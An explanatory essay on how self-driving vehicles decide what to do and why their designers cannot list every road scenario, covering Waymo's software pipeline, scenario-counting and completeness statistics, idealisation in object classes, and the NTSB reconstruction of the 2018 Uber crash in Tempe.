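# Autonomous vehicles and the scenarios their programmers leave out: idealisation, likelihood cut-offs and moral rules

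## How a self-driving vehicle chooses what to do

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or lorry that can drive with nobody at the wheel on at least some roads. Its automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of vehicle rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task "on a sustained basis". That task covers basic control (steering, braking and accelerating) and the real-time planning of manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or giving way.

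Many new cars steer and brake for long stretches using driver assistance, which, unlike an ADS, needs a person to watch the road. UNECE accepts that an assistance system will not handle every situation, because the driver stays in control and remains responsible. An ADS has no driver to make up for what it lacks, so it must manage "all driving situations reasonably expected" within its operational design domain. Deciding which situations are reasonable to expect involves judging how likely they are.

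The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system's makers intend it to drive. A domain might be the mapped streets of a single city, at up to 70 km/h, by day or night, without snow. The company can change it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began to put them back at the end of July (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

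### From a pedestrian at the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 40 km/h along a city street. A woman is standing at the kerb beside a crossing 30 metres ahead, looking at her phone. A gentle stop, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 21 metres. That leaves 9 metres, which the taxi covers in a little under a second, so the software must start braking within that time if the stop is to be gentle.

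The taxi first has to sense her. Waymo's cars use three kinds of sensor, and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) explains what each contributes. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras pick up colour and writing, so they can read traffic lights and street signs. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A stored high-definition map gives the position of the crossing. Conventional, hand-written code does most of the signal processing inside each sensor, but a trained neural network merges the three streams of data.

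The same network does most of the classifying. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that turns the merged sensor data into a list of objects with their attributes, along with a denser numerical description that later stages use. One entry on the list is now a pedestrian, standing still, half a metre from the road. The network learned to recognise pedestrians from a very large number of examples, rather than from a description written by an engineer. In the industry's early years, companies trained a separate module for each job, such as finding pedestrians, tracking cars or detecting when a light turned green. Waymo has since replaced these modules with a few large models, which it says are easier to maintain and make better use of its data.

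The taxi then predicts what might happen next. In Waymo's cars, a trained network also does this step, estimating how likely different futures are. The woman will probably stay where she is for the next three seconds, but there is some chance that she will step onto the crossing and a smaller chance that she will turn and walk along the kerb. The taxi's behaviour depends heavily on those estimates. If the network underestimates the chance that she will step out, the taxi will hold its speed.

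Planning turns the forecast into a path for the taxi, which is a line along the road with a speed at every point. A trained network also proposes this path. A separate layer of onboard software then checks each proposal against hand-written limits based on the vehicle's physics and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes this checking layer as AI-based, so it combines fixed constraints that people chose with learned methods for applying them. A path that took the taxi over the crossing at 40 km/h when the woman was likely to be on it should fail the check.

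A slower model runs alongside the faster one to handle unusual scenes. It is a vision-language model, a network that relates images to words, and it draws on the general knowledge of Google's Gemini. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, and a planner that considered only free space would drive through. The vision-language model can signal the car to turn round or take another route. It is too slow to control the brakes and is unsuited to handling a woman waiting at a crossing.

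The last step is control. Many times a second, a controller compares the taxi's actual position and speed with the planned ones and adjusts the brakes and steering to reduce any difference. The controller usually runs conventional engineering code of a kind much older than self-driving cars.

Some companies instead use an "end-to-end" system, in which a single network turns raw camera images into steering and braking commands. Such a network need not produce separate results, such as "pedestrian" or "probably waiting", that an engineer could inspect. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, objected in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still make things up, and that a car on the road has no refresh button. He was talking about competitors, and his company has an interest in the contrast. But end-to-end systems can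 be hard to inspect, and so, to a lesser degree, can Waymo's own, in which trained networks now handle most of the processing between the sensor and the brake.

### Written and learned behaviour

A written rule is a line of code that pairs a condition with a response, such as stopping before the line if a pedestrian is on the crossing. Anyone with access to the code can read the rule, and it stays the same until somebody edits it. A learned policy is a mapping, produced by training on data, from what the vehicle senses to what it does. It has no line about pedestrians that an engineer could read or change, so engineers shape it indirectly through the examples they supply, the behaviour they reward and the limits they set in the checking layer.

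Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. It also uses records of real trips, in which a model called the Critic flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, adds these to the training data, and tests the retrained software in simulation. It installs the new version in its cars only after a safety review. Because the best models are too large to run in a vehicle, Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large "teacher" models do, and a student model drives the car.

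All of this happens before the taxi meets the woman at the crossing. The car does the calculation that stops it on the street, but that calculation uses a mapping from an earlier release, and work on the mapping may have begun months before that. Waymo (2026) introduced a new simulator, the Waymo World Model, and described software that drives billions of virtual miles through complex scenarios "long before" it meets them on public roads. One demonstration of the simulator shows a vehicle coming the wrong way.

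The designers of a self-driving vehicle have to decide in advance how it should respond, whereas a human driver can decide on the spot. Someone who sees a mattress slide off a van ahead has probably never thought about mattresses, but can use a lifetime of general knowledge to choose what to do. The contrast is not absolute. People brake out of habit, and they hardly decide anything when they have only half a second to react. A trained network may also respond sensibly to a mattress if its training data included enough other debris. But if the designers did not think of a case and the data contained nothing like it, the vehicle will still act, but in a way that nobody chose.

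Deciding in advance how a car will behave also shifts the choice from the driver to engineers. A driver who swerves makes a single decision under pressure, whereas an engineer who sets how cautiously a car passes a waiting pedestrian has time to reflect and consult colleagues, and that setting applies to every car that runs the software.

### Scenario types and concrete scenarios

To plan ahead, designers need a way of describing situations that have not happened yet. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, set out a standard one. A scene is a snapshot of the road at one instant. A scenario is a sequence of such snapshots, one for each step from 0 to $n$:

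$$\big( (v_i, e_i) \big)_{i=0}^{n}$$

Here $v_i$ is the state of the vehicle under test at step $i$, and $e_i$ is the state of the moving objects around it. A state includes position, speed and any other relevant properties. The map, which contains the road layout and signs, stays the same throughout the sequence.

Giving every one of those values a number produces a concrete scenario, which is one fully specified course of events. A scenario type is a class of concrete scenarios that designers treat as alike. "A car cuts in" is a scenario type, and "a car cuts in from the left on a dry, straight motorway" is a narrower one. In one concrete scenario, the self-driving car is travelling at 100 km/h in the middle of its lane. A second car, travelling at a steady 80 km/h, crosses the lane line with a gap of 20 metres between the two bumpers. The road is dry and level, and nobody else is nearby.

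How hard must the self-driving car brake? If it starts at once and the other car holds its speed, the deceleration it needs is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed and $d$ is the gap. A difference of 20 km/h is 5.6 metres per second, so over 20 metres the answer is about 0.8 metres per second squared, which a passenger would barely notice. Now let the second car do 60 km/h and leave only 8 metres. The answer rises to 7.7, close to the most that ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. UNECE, in its rules for driver assistance, counts a collision as imminent when braking below 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent it. So the same scenario type, "a car cuts in", includes a non-event and an emergency.

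Designers cannot handle every concrete scenario separately, so they group them, relying on assumptions about the vehicle. Li and colleagues identify two that testers usually leave unstated. The first is that a vehicle that passes a hard case will also pass the easier ones. The second is that a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre from some starting point would also complete it from any intermediate point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not satisfy these properties. The same may not be true of commercial fleets, whose software outsiders cannot examine in the same way. Still, passing a test at a gap of 8 metres is weaker evidence that a vehicle would pass at 20 metres than common sense would suggest.

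### Where driverless services run in late 2026

Robotaxis are now common in several cities. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as next, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), and it plans to open in London and Tokyo. The company says it gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. It has about 4,000 vehicles, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are also expanding their services, and that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes.

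The other very large operator is the Chinese technology company Baidu, which runs Apollo Go. According to Baidu's results for the third quarter of 2026, summarised in *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026), Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October, including places where it was only testing. It drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the quarter and had passed 390 million in total. It sells fully driverless rides in Dubai and is testing in London and Hong Kong.

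Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to data from the state's Public Utilities Commission that Hubbard analyses. Over the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, and its remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles.

An event that happens on average once in a million miles, which is farther than most people will ever drive, would have happened to one company about 33 times in California in those three months. Even with this experience and billions of simulated miles, Waymo calls it "impossible to find every edge case on the road".

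Designers handle the endless variety of road scenarios in roughly the following order. First, they simplify the road by grouping concrete scenarios into a manageable number of types. Next, they leave out cases whose probability falls below a stated or implied threshold, the likelihood cut-off. They then write a rule or train a response for the remaining cases. Some of these instructions are moral rules, because they determine who bears how much of the risk or harm. Finally, designers provide a fallback for everything else, which often means bringing the vehicle to a stable stop, its minimal risk condition.

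## Why the list of scenarios cannot be completed

A list of road scenarios can fall short in three ways. It may be too long for anyone to work through. It may omit scenarios that nobody thought of. And even if it were complete, its makers might be unable to tell, because their only evidence would be a sample of past driving. Faster computers help with processing a long list but not with finding what is missing from it. More driving does reveal missing scenarios, but rarer ones take longer to appear.

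### The number of combinations

Every condition that can vary on the road, such as a speed, a gap or the grip of the surface, adds a dimension to the space of possible scenarios. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, measure the volume of that space by multiplying the ranges together:

$$V = (b_1 - a_1)(b_2 - a_2)\cdots(b_N - a_N) \times m_1 m_2 \cdots m_M$$

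For each of the $N$ conditions that vary continuously, such as speed, the formula takes the highest value, $b$, minus the lowest, $a$. For each of the $M$ conditions that come as separate options, such as a wet or dry road, it takes the number of options, $m$.

A concrete scenario is a single point in this space and has no volume, so no finite number of tests could fill it. Zhao and colleagues therefore let each test stand for a small box around its point, reaching a distance $w_i$ either way along each continuous condition. The number of tests is the volume of the space divided by the volume of one box, rounded up:

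$$n = \left\lceil \frac{V}{\prod_{i} 2w_i} \right\rceil$$

Suppose another car cuts in front of a self-driving car. The self-driving car's speed ranges from 80 to 130 km/h, the other car's speed from 50 to 100 km/h, and the gap between them from 5 to 55 metres. The road is wet or dry, and the other car comes from the left or the right. The volume of this space of scenarios is 50 × 50 × 50 × 2 × 2, or 500,000. If each test result holds within 2.5 km/h of each speed tested and 2.5 metres of the gap tested, it covers a volume of 125, so 4,000 tests are enough. Halving those tolerances raises the number to 32,000. The formula doesn't determine the tolerances, so somebody has to choose them.

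A simulator can easily complete 4,000 runs, but five conditions describe very little of a road. Suppose there are ten: the two vehicles' speeds, the gap between them, the sharpness of the cut-in, the lane width, the gradient, the bend, the grip, the rain and the light. With ten values each, they make $10^{10}$ concrete scenarios, which would take about 317 years to test at one second each. Adding a second road user with five such conditions multiplies the count by 100,000. A million simulators running in parallel would finish the first ten billion scenarios in under three hours, but would need almost 32 years with the second road user included. A third road user, also with five conditions, would raise that to about 3 million years.

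The order of events also adds to the count. Five cars that reach a junction together can go through it in 120 different orders, and ten cars in about 3.6 million. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with several interacting cars in which the possibilities also grow factorially, and finds that writing them all out is "practically impossible" even with numbers as small as three and two.

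Engineers can reduce the number of tests by dropping conditions, although *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that a standard method for deciding how many to drop does not check whether the simulated outcomes change. They can also test every combination of any three conditions rather than of all ten. This takes at least 1,000 tests, and perhaps not many more, instead of ten billion, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when four conditions combine.

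Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, estimated how many scenarios would be equivalent to the huge test distance needed for a purely statistical proof of safety, and how many a developer could feasibly simulate. The required number was about ten times the feasible one. Several years of faster computing could plausibly close that gap, so the number of scenarios may be the easiest part of the problem to solve. Amersbach and Winner were more worried about whether anyone had a representative catalogue of scenarios to simulate.

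### New objects and new exceptions

Counting scenarios this way works only if somebody has already written down the right conditions. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, mention the kangaroo as an example of how a single new object can make a catalogue incomplete. The catalogue might already include animals of that size, but a kangaroo travels in bounds, so software that predicts the paths of animals that walk and run may misjudge where it will be a second later. To include it, the designers need to add a dimension for how an animal moves, which a finer grid over the old dimensions would not provide.

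*Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier et al., 2020) describes road traffic as an "open parameter space". In chess, by contrast, the kinds of piece are fixed, even though there are far more positions than anyone could list.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made a similar distinction between open and closed worlds in TrustedReviews' *Getting driverless cars to make ethical decisions is 'impossible', says Oxford professor*. His example was a rule that a car should stop whenever there is a cat in the road. The rule needs an exception if a big truck is following at 70 mph and the driver's children are in the car, because stopping would risk their lives to save the cat. Floridi argued that nobody can say where the exceptions end.

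It is easy to carry his example further. The exception for the truck no longer holds if the truck has plenty of room to brake. Nor does it hold if the next lane is empty and the car can move over, unless a motorcyclist is coming up fast in that lane. Each step depends on something that the step before it did not mention. Ten yes-or-no conditions of this kind give 1,024 combinations, which a patient team could settle one by one. But the team would have no way to show that the tenth condition was the last. (Philosophers of law discuss a related difficulty as the open texture of rules.)

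Floridi's argument about exceptions is sound for written lists, but it does not show that a car needs a finished list to drive. He concluded that an ethics algorithm for cars was impossible, and he found it hard to imagine a driverless car making a trip from Oxford to Rome unless he could take the wheel. Driverless taxis now carry passengers every day with unfinished lists, although they do so within a chosen operational design domain and with remote staff to help when a car gets stuck.

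Safety engineers have had to adapt to the same problem, because their older methods treat danger as a malfunction, meaning a departure from a written specification of what the system should do. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) explains that nobody can write a full specification for a self-driving car because its surroundings are too unpredictable. A car can therefore do something dangerous even when every part works. A newer standard, ISO 21448, divides scenarios into safe and unsafe, known and unknown, and calls for developers to reduce the unsafe ones, including those they do not know about. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) states that the standard requires testing for unknown scenarios, for example by simulation with randomised scenarios, and that even a careful description of the design domain may not capture everything that can happen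 inside it.

### Estimating what is missing from a sample

Even if the list of scenarios does run out in practice, a team may not have reached the end of it when its search stops finding new types. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compares two automated searches for the different ways in which driving software can crash, each running for 1,600 steps. The older method, Legend, levelled off at 11 types of collision. The newer one, which looks for conflicts between road users and develops them into crashes, went on finding rare types and averaged 13. A team that had only Legend could have concluded that there were 11 types in total. The newer method's total varied from 12 to 14 between runs, so 13 is not a natural stopping point either.

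Hauer and colleagues replaced the impression of a flattening curve with a calculation. They borrowed the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random football stickers a collector must get before the album is full. Scenario types take the place of the stickers, and recorded driving supplies the draws. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into $N$ known types and count them, which gives each type $j$ a probability $p_j$.
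2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with probability $p_{\text{new}}$, and scale the others down to $(1 - p_{\text{new}})\,p_j$ so that everything still sums to 1.
3. Have a computer draw types at random until every one, including the imaginary one, has come up at least once. Repeat this many times, and find the number of draws $S$ by which a chosen share $\tau$ of the repetitions, say 95%, had finished.
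4. Compare $S$ with the number of scenarios actually recorded. If the recording is longer, a missing type as common as $p_{\text{new}}$ would very probably have shown up, and collection can stop.

The imaginary type makes the method useful because, without it, the calculation would give only the time needed to see every type already on the list.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the wait for it determines the answer, and a short derivation can replace the simulation. The chance that it fails to appear in $S$ independent draws is

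$$(1 - p_{\text{new}})^S \approx e^{-p_{\text{new}} S}$$

Setting this equal to the tolerated risk of a miss, $1 - \tau$, and solving for $S$ gives

$$S \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\tau)\big)}{p_{\text{new}}}$$

At 95% confidence the logarithm is close to 3, so the number of scenarios needed is about 3 divided by the probability. The table compares this formula with two of the four cases that Hauer and colleagues simulated, both at 95% confidence.

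| $p_{\text{new}}$ | Formula | Simulation, 15 motorway types | Simulation, 30 city types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 2,996 | 2,991 | 46,007 |
| 0.0001 | 29,957 | 29,966 | 47,876 |
| 0.00001 | 299,573 | 332,544 | 299,600 |

For the motorway types, the simulation and the formula agree almost exactly in the top two rows. In the bottom row the simulation is 11% higher than the formula. This difference is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the derivation does not explain it. The second motorway distribution, with 45 types, shows the same excess.

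The city column departs from the formula for a different reason. Fifteen of the 30 known types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so a collector waits longer for them than for an imaginary type at 0.001. If $k$ types share the lowest probability $p$, the formula becomes roughly $\ln(k/(1-\tau))/p$. Five types at 0.0001 would need about 46,050 scenarios, and adding the imaginary one as a sixth would raise that to 47,875. Both numbers are very close to the simulated ones, so the city distribution probably had about five types at or near 0.0001.

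Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four distributions, including both of those in the table. The other came from US driving data that earlier researchers had sorted by hand into six types. The experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate how many scenario types real traffic contains or how rare they are, although the formula still holds because it follows from probability theory whatever the data. The method also assumes that scenarios are drawn independently, but a fleet that drives the same streets every day does not sample them that way. Hauer and colleagues note that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in the mountains.

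### Complete down to some probability

If $p_{\text{new}}$ is zero, the formula gives an infinite answer, so a list of scenarios can be called complete only down to some probability. Hauer and colleagues illustrate this with 50,000 recorded motorway scenarios. It takes 46,561 recorded scenarios to say with 99% confidence that no scenario type with a probability of 0.0001 or more is missing, so their list is complete at that level. Lowering the probability to 0.00001 raises the requirement to 512,982, and the same list is no longer complete. They admit that they cannot say which probability to choose. Driving data cannot settle that choice, although some regulators have written a probability into law.

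The same calculation applies to distance. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering a kind of event that happens on average once in 10 million miles. Waymo drove slightly more than that in California in the third quarter of 2026. The company has reported 200 million driverless miles in total, enough for a 95% chance of encountering a kind of event that happens about once in 67 million miles. These figures assume that the events occur independently, that someone recognises each one as new, and that the roads stay the same while the miles accumulate.

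A sound guarantee that each missing type of scenario is rare does not limit how common the missing types are together. Suppose that 1% of all driving consists of 100,000 different oddities, each with a probability of one in ten million. About 500 of them will appear in 50,000 recorded scenarios, nearly all only once, and be added to the list. Each of the other 99,500 is far rarer than one in 10,000, so it is still true that no type that common is missing, but together they make up almost 1% of driving.

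Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method published in 1953, can estimate this total. Its simplest form divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of samples. Here that is 500 divided by 50,000, or 1%, which is very close to the true value. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to cases that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer times than some chosen minimum, since a few examples may not be enough to learn from. It seems better for a developer to ask how large the total is than whether the list is complete, because the answer can improve gradually.

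*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) considers what happens if the events that expose a vehicle's weaknesses have a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds of event together make up a substantial share of the total. Developers could then fix every hazard they had found and still be unable to afford to find enough of the remaining ones to be highly confident that the vehicle is safe.

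### How the categories change the answer

The discussion so far has taken the scenario types as given, but people or programs have to define them. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tested how much the definitions matter. They used highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways, cut into three-second scenarios with up to nine vehicles each. They ran a neural network three times to group the scenarios, which produced catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories. They then applied the coupon collector method to each catalogue.

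For the same recordings, with $p_{\text{new}}$ at 0.001 and 95% confidence, the catalogue of 64 categories required 3,853 scenarios, the one with 128 required 29,986, and the one with 253 required 35,773. Finer sorting produces rarer categories, which take longer to collect. The training set held 9,841 scenarios, which was more than enough for the coarsest catalogue but less than a third of what either of the finer ones required.

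Roßberg and colleagues present this as contradicting Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of types hardly matters, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. The count depends on the probability of the rarest types, as was already clear from the 46,007 in the invented city data, and the number of categories matters because splitting tends to make some of them rare. When $p_{\text{new}}$ was 0.00001, the imaginary type was again the rarest, and all three catalogues needed about 300,000.

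Two features of the experiment limit how much can be concluded from its exact numbers. A full calculation would have taken trillions of simulations, so the researchers stopped at 100,000, and the results vary by thousands from run to run. They had also balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common, whereas real motorway drivers stay in lane most of the time. The probabilities in the catalogue therefore differ from those on the road, and so does the probability threshold above which the catalogue counts as complete.

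The general result does not depend on those details. Designers can make a list look complete by using fewer, broader categories, but a broad category such as "a car cuts in" may include both harmless events and emergencies. If they split the category to separate the two, they no longer have enough data to show that the list is complete.

Claims of "100% coverage" need reading with this in mind. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, also worked with highD, treating each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as if it were the self-driving car. They chose ten scenario categories, such as cutting in and overtaking, and 18 tags, such as "truck" or "in front, left lane". Their tag-based measure is

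$$\text{Coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|} \sum_{l \in L} \sum_{c \in C} \min\big(n, N(l,c)\big)$$

where $L$ is the set of tags, $C$ is the set of categories, and $N(l,c)$ is the number of recorded scenarios in category $c$ that carry tag $l$. With $n$ set to 10, coverage was 100%. This means that for each of the 180 pairings of a tag and a category, the data held at least ten examples. It does not mean that the data held everything that happens on a motorway. None of the 18 tags described rain, debris or an animal, and leaving them out cost nothing in the score.

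A second measure, the share of recorded moments that fall inside at least one scenario, was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, there was either no other vehicle around or none doing anything on the researchers' list. Adding a category for driving with nobody ahead would have raised the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage can mean little, because two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also cover every moment. They distinguish coverage from completeness, which means that the data and the descriptions leave out no relevant details. They did not yet have a measure of completeness.

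Newer tools make coverage easier to calculate, but they do not complete the list. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro trained a small model to label driving scenes from data that a vehicle's perception software already produces. The labels come from a list of 95 kinds of conflict from an earlier American study of ordinary drivers. Developers can use SCOUT to find that their fleet has rarely met a listed conflict, such as a head-on approach, but not to discover kinds of conflict missing from the list.

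Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues for something close to sampling scenarios instead of listing them, with automatic trains as his main example. He would describe the domain by its properties, assign probabilities to them, and draw test cases in proportion. The proportions matter a great deal because they affect the measured accuracy. If a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, its accuracy will be 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on one with 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the figure is 90.7%.

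Sampling scenarios in proportion to how often they occur allows an estimate of the failure rate even if nobody has listed every scenario. But about 30,000 representative tests without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The sampling also never produces a property that nobody thought to put into the model.

### Whether general rules make the list unnecessary

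A sceptic may say that all this effort is misdirected, because nobody needs to list the cases that a general rule already covers. A car could follow the rule of staying far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop even if that vehicle stops dead. For a car travelling at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $a$, and ignoring reaction time, the gap $d$ must satisfy

$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This one line applies to every speed and every gap, which is an infinite number of concrete scenarios.

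Zhao and colleagues describe how engineers do this on a larger scale. They translate a requirement such as "never be in a collision" into a logical formula that must hold at every moment up to some time limit. They can then check it with reachability analysis, which computes every position the vehicles could reach within that time. In the ideal case, where the translation is faithful and the model of the world is perfect, the method covers 100% of the simulated scenarios without sampling. The order of events can be handled in a similar way. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* suggests describing each car as a separate process, so that the description implicitly includes every order in which the cars might act.

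The objection is right for conditions that change the correct response smoothly. With braking of 5 metres per second squared, the rule requires a gap of 77 metres at 100 km/h and 79 metres at 101 km/h, so the list doesn't need a separate entry for 100.5 km/h. This smoothness also justifies using one test to represent a range of nearby scenarios, as Zhao and colleagues do in their count.

One added detail can reverse the correct response. A red light means stop, but if a police officer is standing in the junction and waving traffic through, the car should go. There is no halfway response between stopping and going, and a million tests at red lights without an officer would not reveal the exception. In Floridi's cat example, the truck likewise changes the correct response from braking to not braking.

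A defender of general rules can reasonably answer that the cat case calls for a better rule, such as choosing the action with the least expected harm. Under that rule, the truck needs no separate exception, because a crash that might kill children outweighs the death of a cat. The same calculation covers the motorcyclist in the next lane, so nobody has to write these exceptions down in advance.

But somebody has to decide which things on the road the calculation counts, how they move, and what is likely to follow from each action. A calculation about collisions would leave out the police officer's authority over traffic, which changes what the car should do, and one about free space would leave out the fire in Waymo's example of the burning vehicle. A general rule shortens the list considerably, because a few dozen features can combine into billions of scenarios. But the rule still needs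 a list of features, and the kangaroo is as much a problem for that list as for the list of scenarios.

Zhao and colleagues expect formal methods to fall short of 100% in practice, because the model always differs somewhat from the world, the vehicle cannot always do what the rule requires, and the calculations become too large. Assumptions about other people are a particular weakness. If the software assumed that every nearby driver was trying to hit the vehicle, it would predict a collision every few seconds and be useless. It therefore has to assume that other drivers will behave somewhat reasonably, and a driver coming the wrong way up the road falls outside that assumption.

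Even where the correct response varies smoothly, the vehicle's actual response may not, as tests of autopilots by Li and colleagues showed. Hauer and colleagues describe a car changing lanes into a gap between two others. One version of its software changes lanes but leaves too little room. A second version, set to keep a slightly larger distance, does not change lanes at all. Developers therefore cannot use the test that exposed the fault in the first version to check how the second changes lanes, and they need new tests.

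Such jumps are a problem for testers who rely on an evenly spaced grid. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites earlier work in which a grid missed scenarios more dangerous than any it included. Hauer and colleagues recommend looking at the extremes of each scenario type, where failures are more likely. This works for gaps and speeds, whose extremes are easy to find. But a police officer standing in a junction is not an extreme value of any such quantity, so designers must either think of that scenario themselves or learn of it when a vehicle encounters it on the road.

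## How road situations are simplified before rules are written

After designers choose which features of the road to include, they have to describe them in a form that software can use. Every such description is simpler than the road itself, and some simplifications are riskier than others.

### Abstraction, idealisation and approximation

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished two ways of simplifying in *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987). Abstraction leaves something out without saying anything false, while idealisation assumes something that is false or not always true. O'Neill was answering critics who complained that theories of rights were too abstract. All reasoning leaves something out, so she thought many of these complaints were really about idealisation, such as assuming that people are more rational or independent than anyone is.

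A self-driving car's record of the van ahead might include its position, speed and size but not its colour. Leaving out the colour is an abstraction, and the record is true whatever colour the van is. If the programmers also assume that the van will never slow down faster than 8 metres per second squared, they are idealising, because some vans can brake harder than that and a van that hits a wall will slow down faster.

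An approximation is a value known to be slightly off, such as a gap of 41.3 metres that the software stores as 41. The error has a known limit, so a designer can allow for it with a small margin. The error in the assumption about the van has no such limit. The assumption holds on nearly every trip, but when it fails, it may be wrong by a very large amount.

The distinction between leaving something out and making an assumption about it is less firm in software than in philosophy, because a car has to act on whatever description it has. If the description does not mention the road's grip, a philosopher can leave the matter open, but a car must use some figure for its deceleration to decide when to start braking. If that figure is 7 metres per second squared, the car has in effect assumed a dry road, so the omission becomes a false assumption when it rains.

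### Object classes and their assumed behaviour

Driving software usually sorts what it senses into classes before it predicts anything. One early system is unusually well documented because it killed someone in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, while Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed account of how the system worked.

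The system classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or, when it could not identify them, "other". It had to put someone pushing a bicycle into one of these four classes.

The software assigned each class of object assumptions about behaviour, which Uber's engineers called goals. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along it, and it could assume the same of a bicycle. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary, so the object counted as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crossing also had no explicit goal. The software could still use the pedestrian's observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

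The software predicted a path by combining the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning the places where it had already detected the object. If the object's class changed, the software discarded the history and started again.

Most of these simplifications are usually sensible. Vehicles usually follow their lanes, and an unidentified object is often a bin or a bag. Assuming an object has a goal also lets the software predict its path from a single observation, without first tracking its movement.

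### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, at a point with no crossing. A Volvo controlled by Uber's system was approaching at about 72 km/h, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 107 metres away. The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct what the software did next.

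| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
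| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had walked too far for that to work, and the software registered an emergency.

It then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because the system was prone to false alarms and might otherwise brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over, although the system did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the software calculated that even its hardest permitted braking could not prevent the collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

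Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. The limit was 5 metres per second squared for each second, so reaching the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared took more than a second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within those limits would still have led to an impact at more than 50 km/h. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been below 40 km/h, which is much more survivable. Avoiding the collision would have required a correct prediction several seconds earlier.

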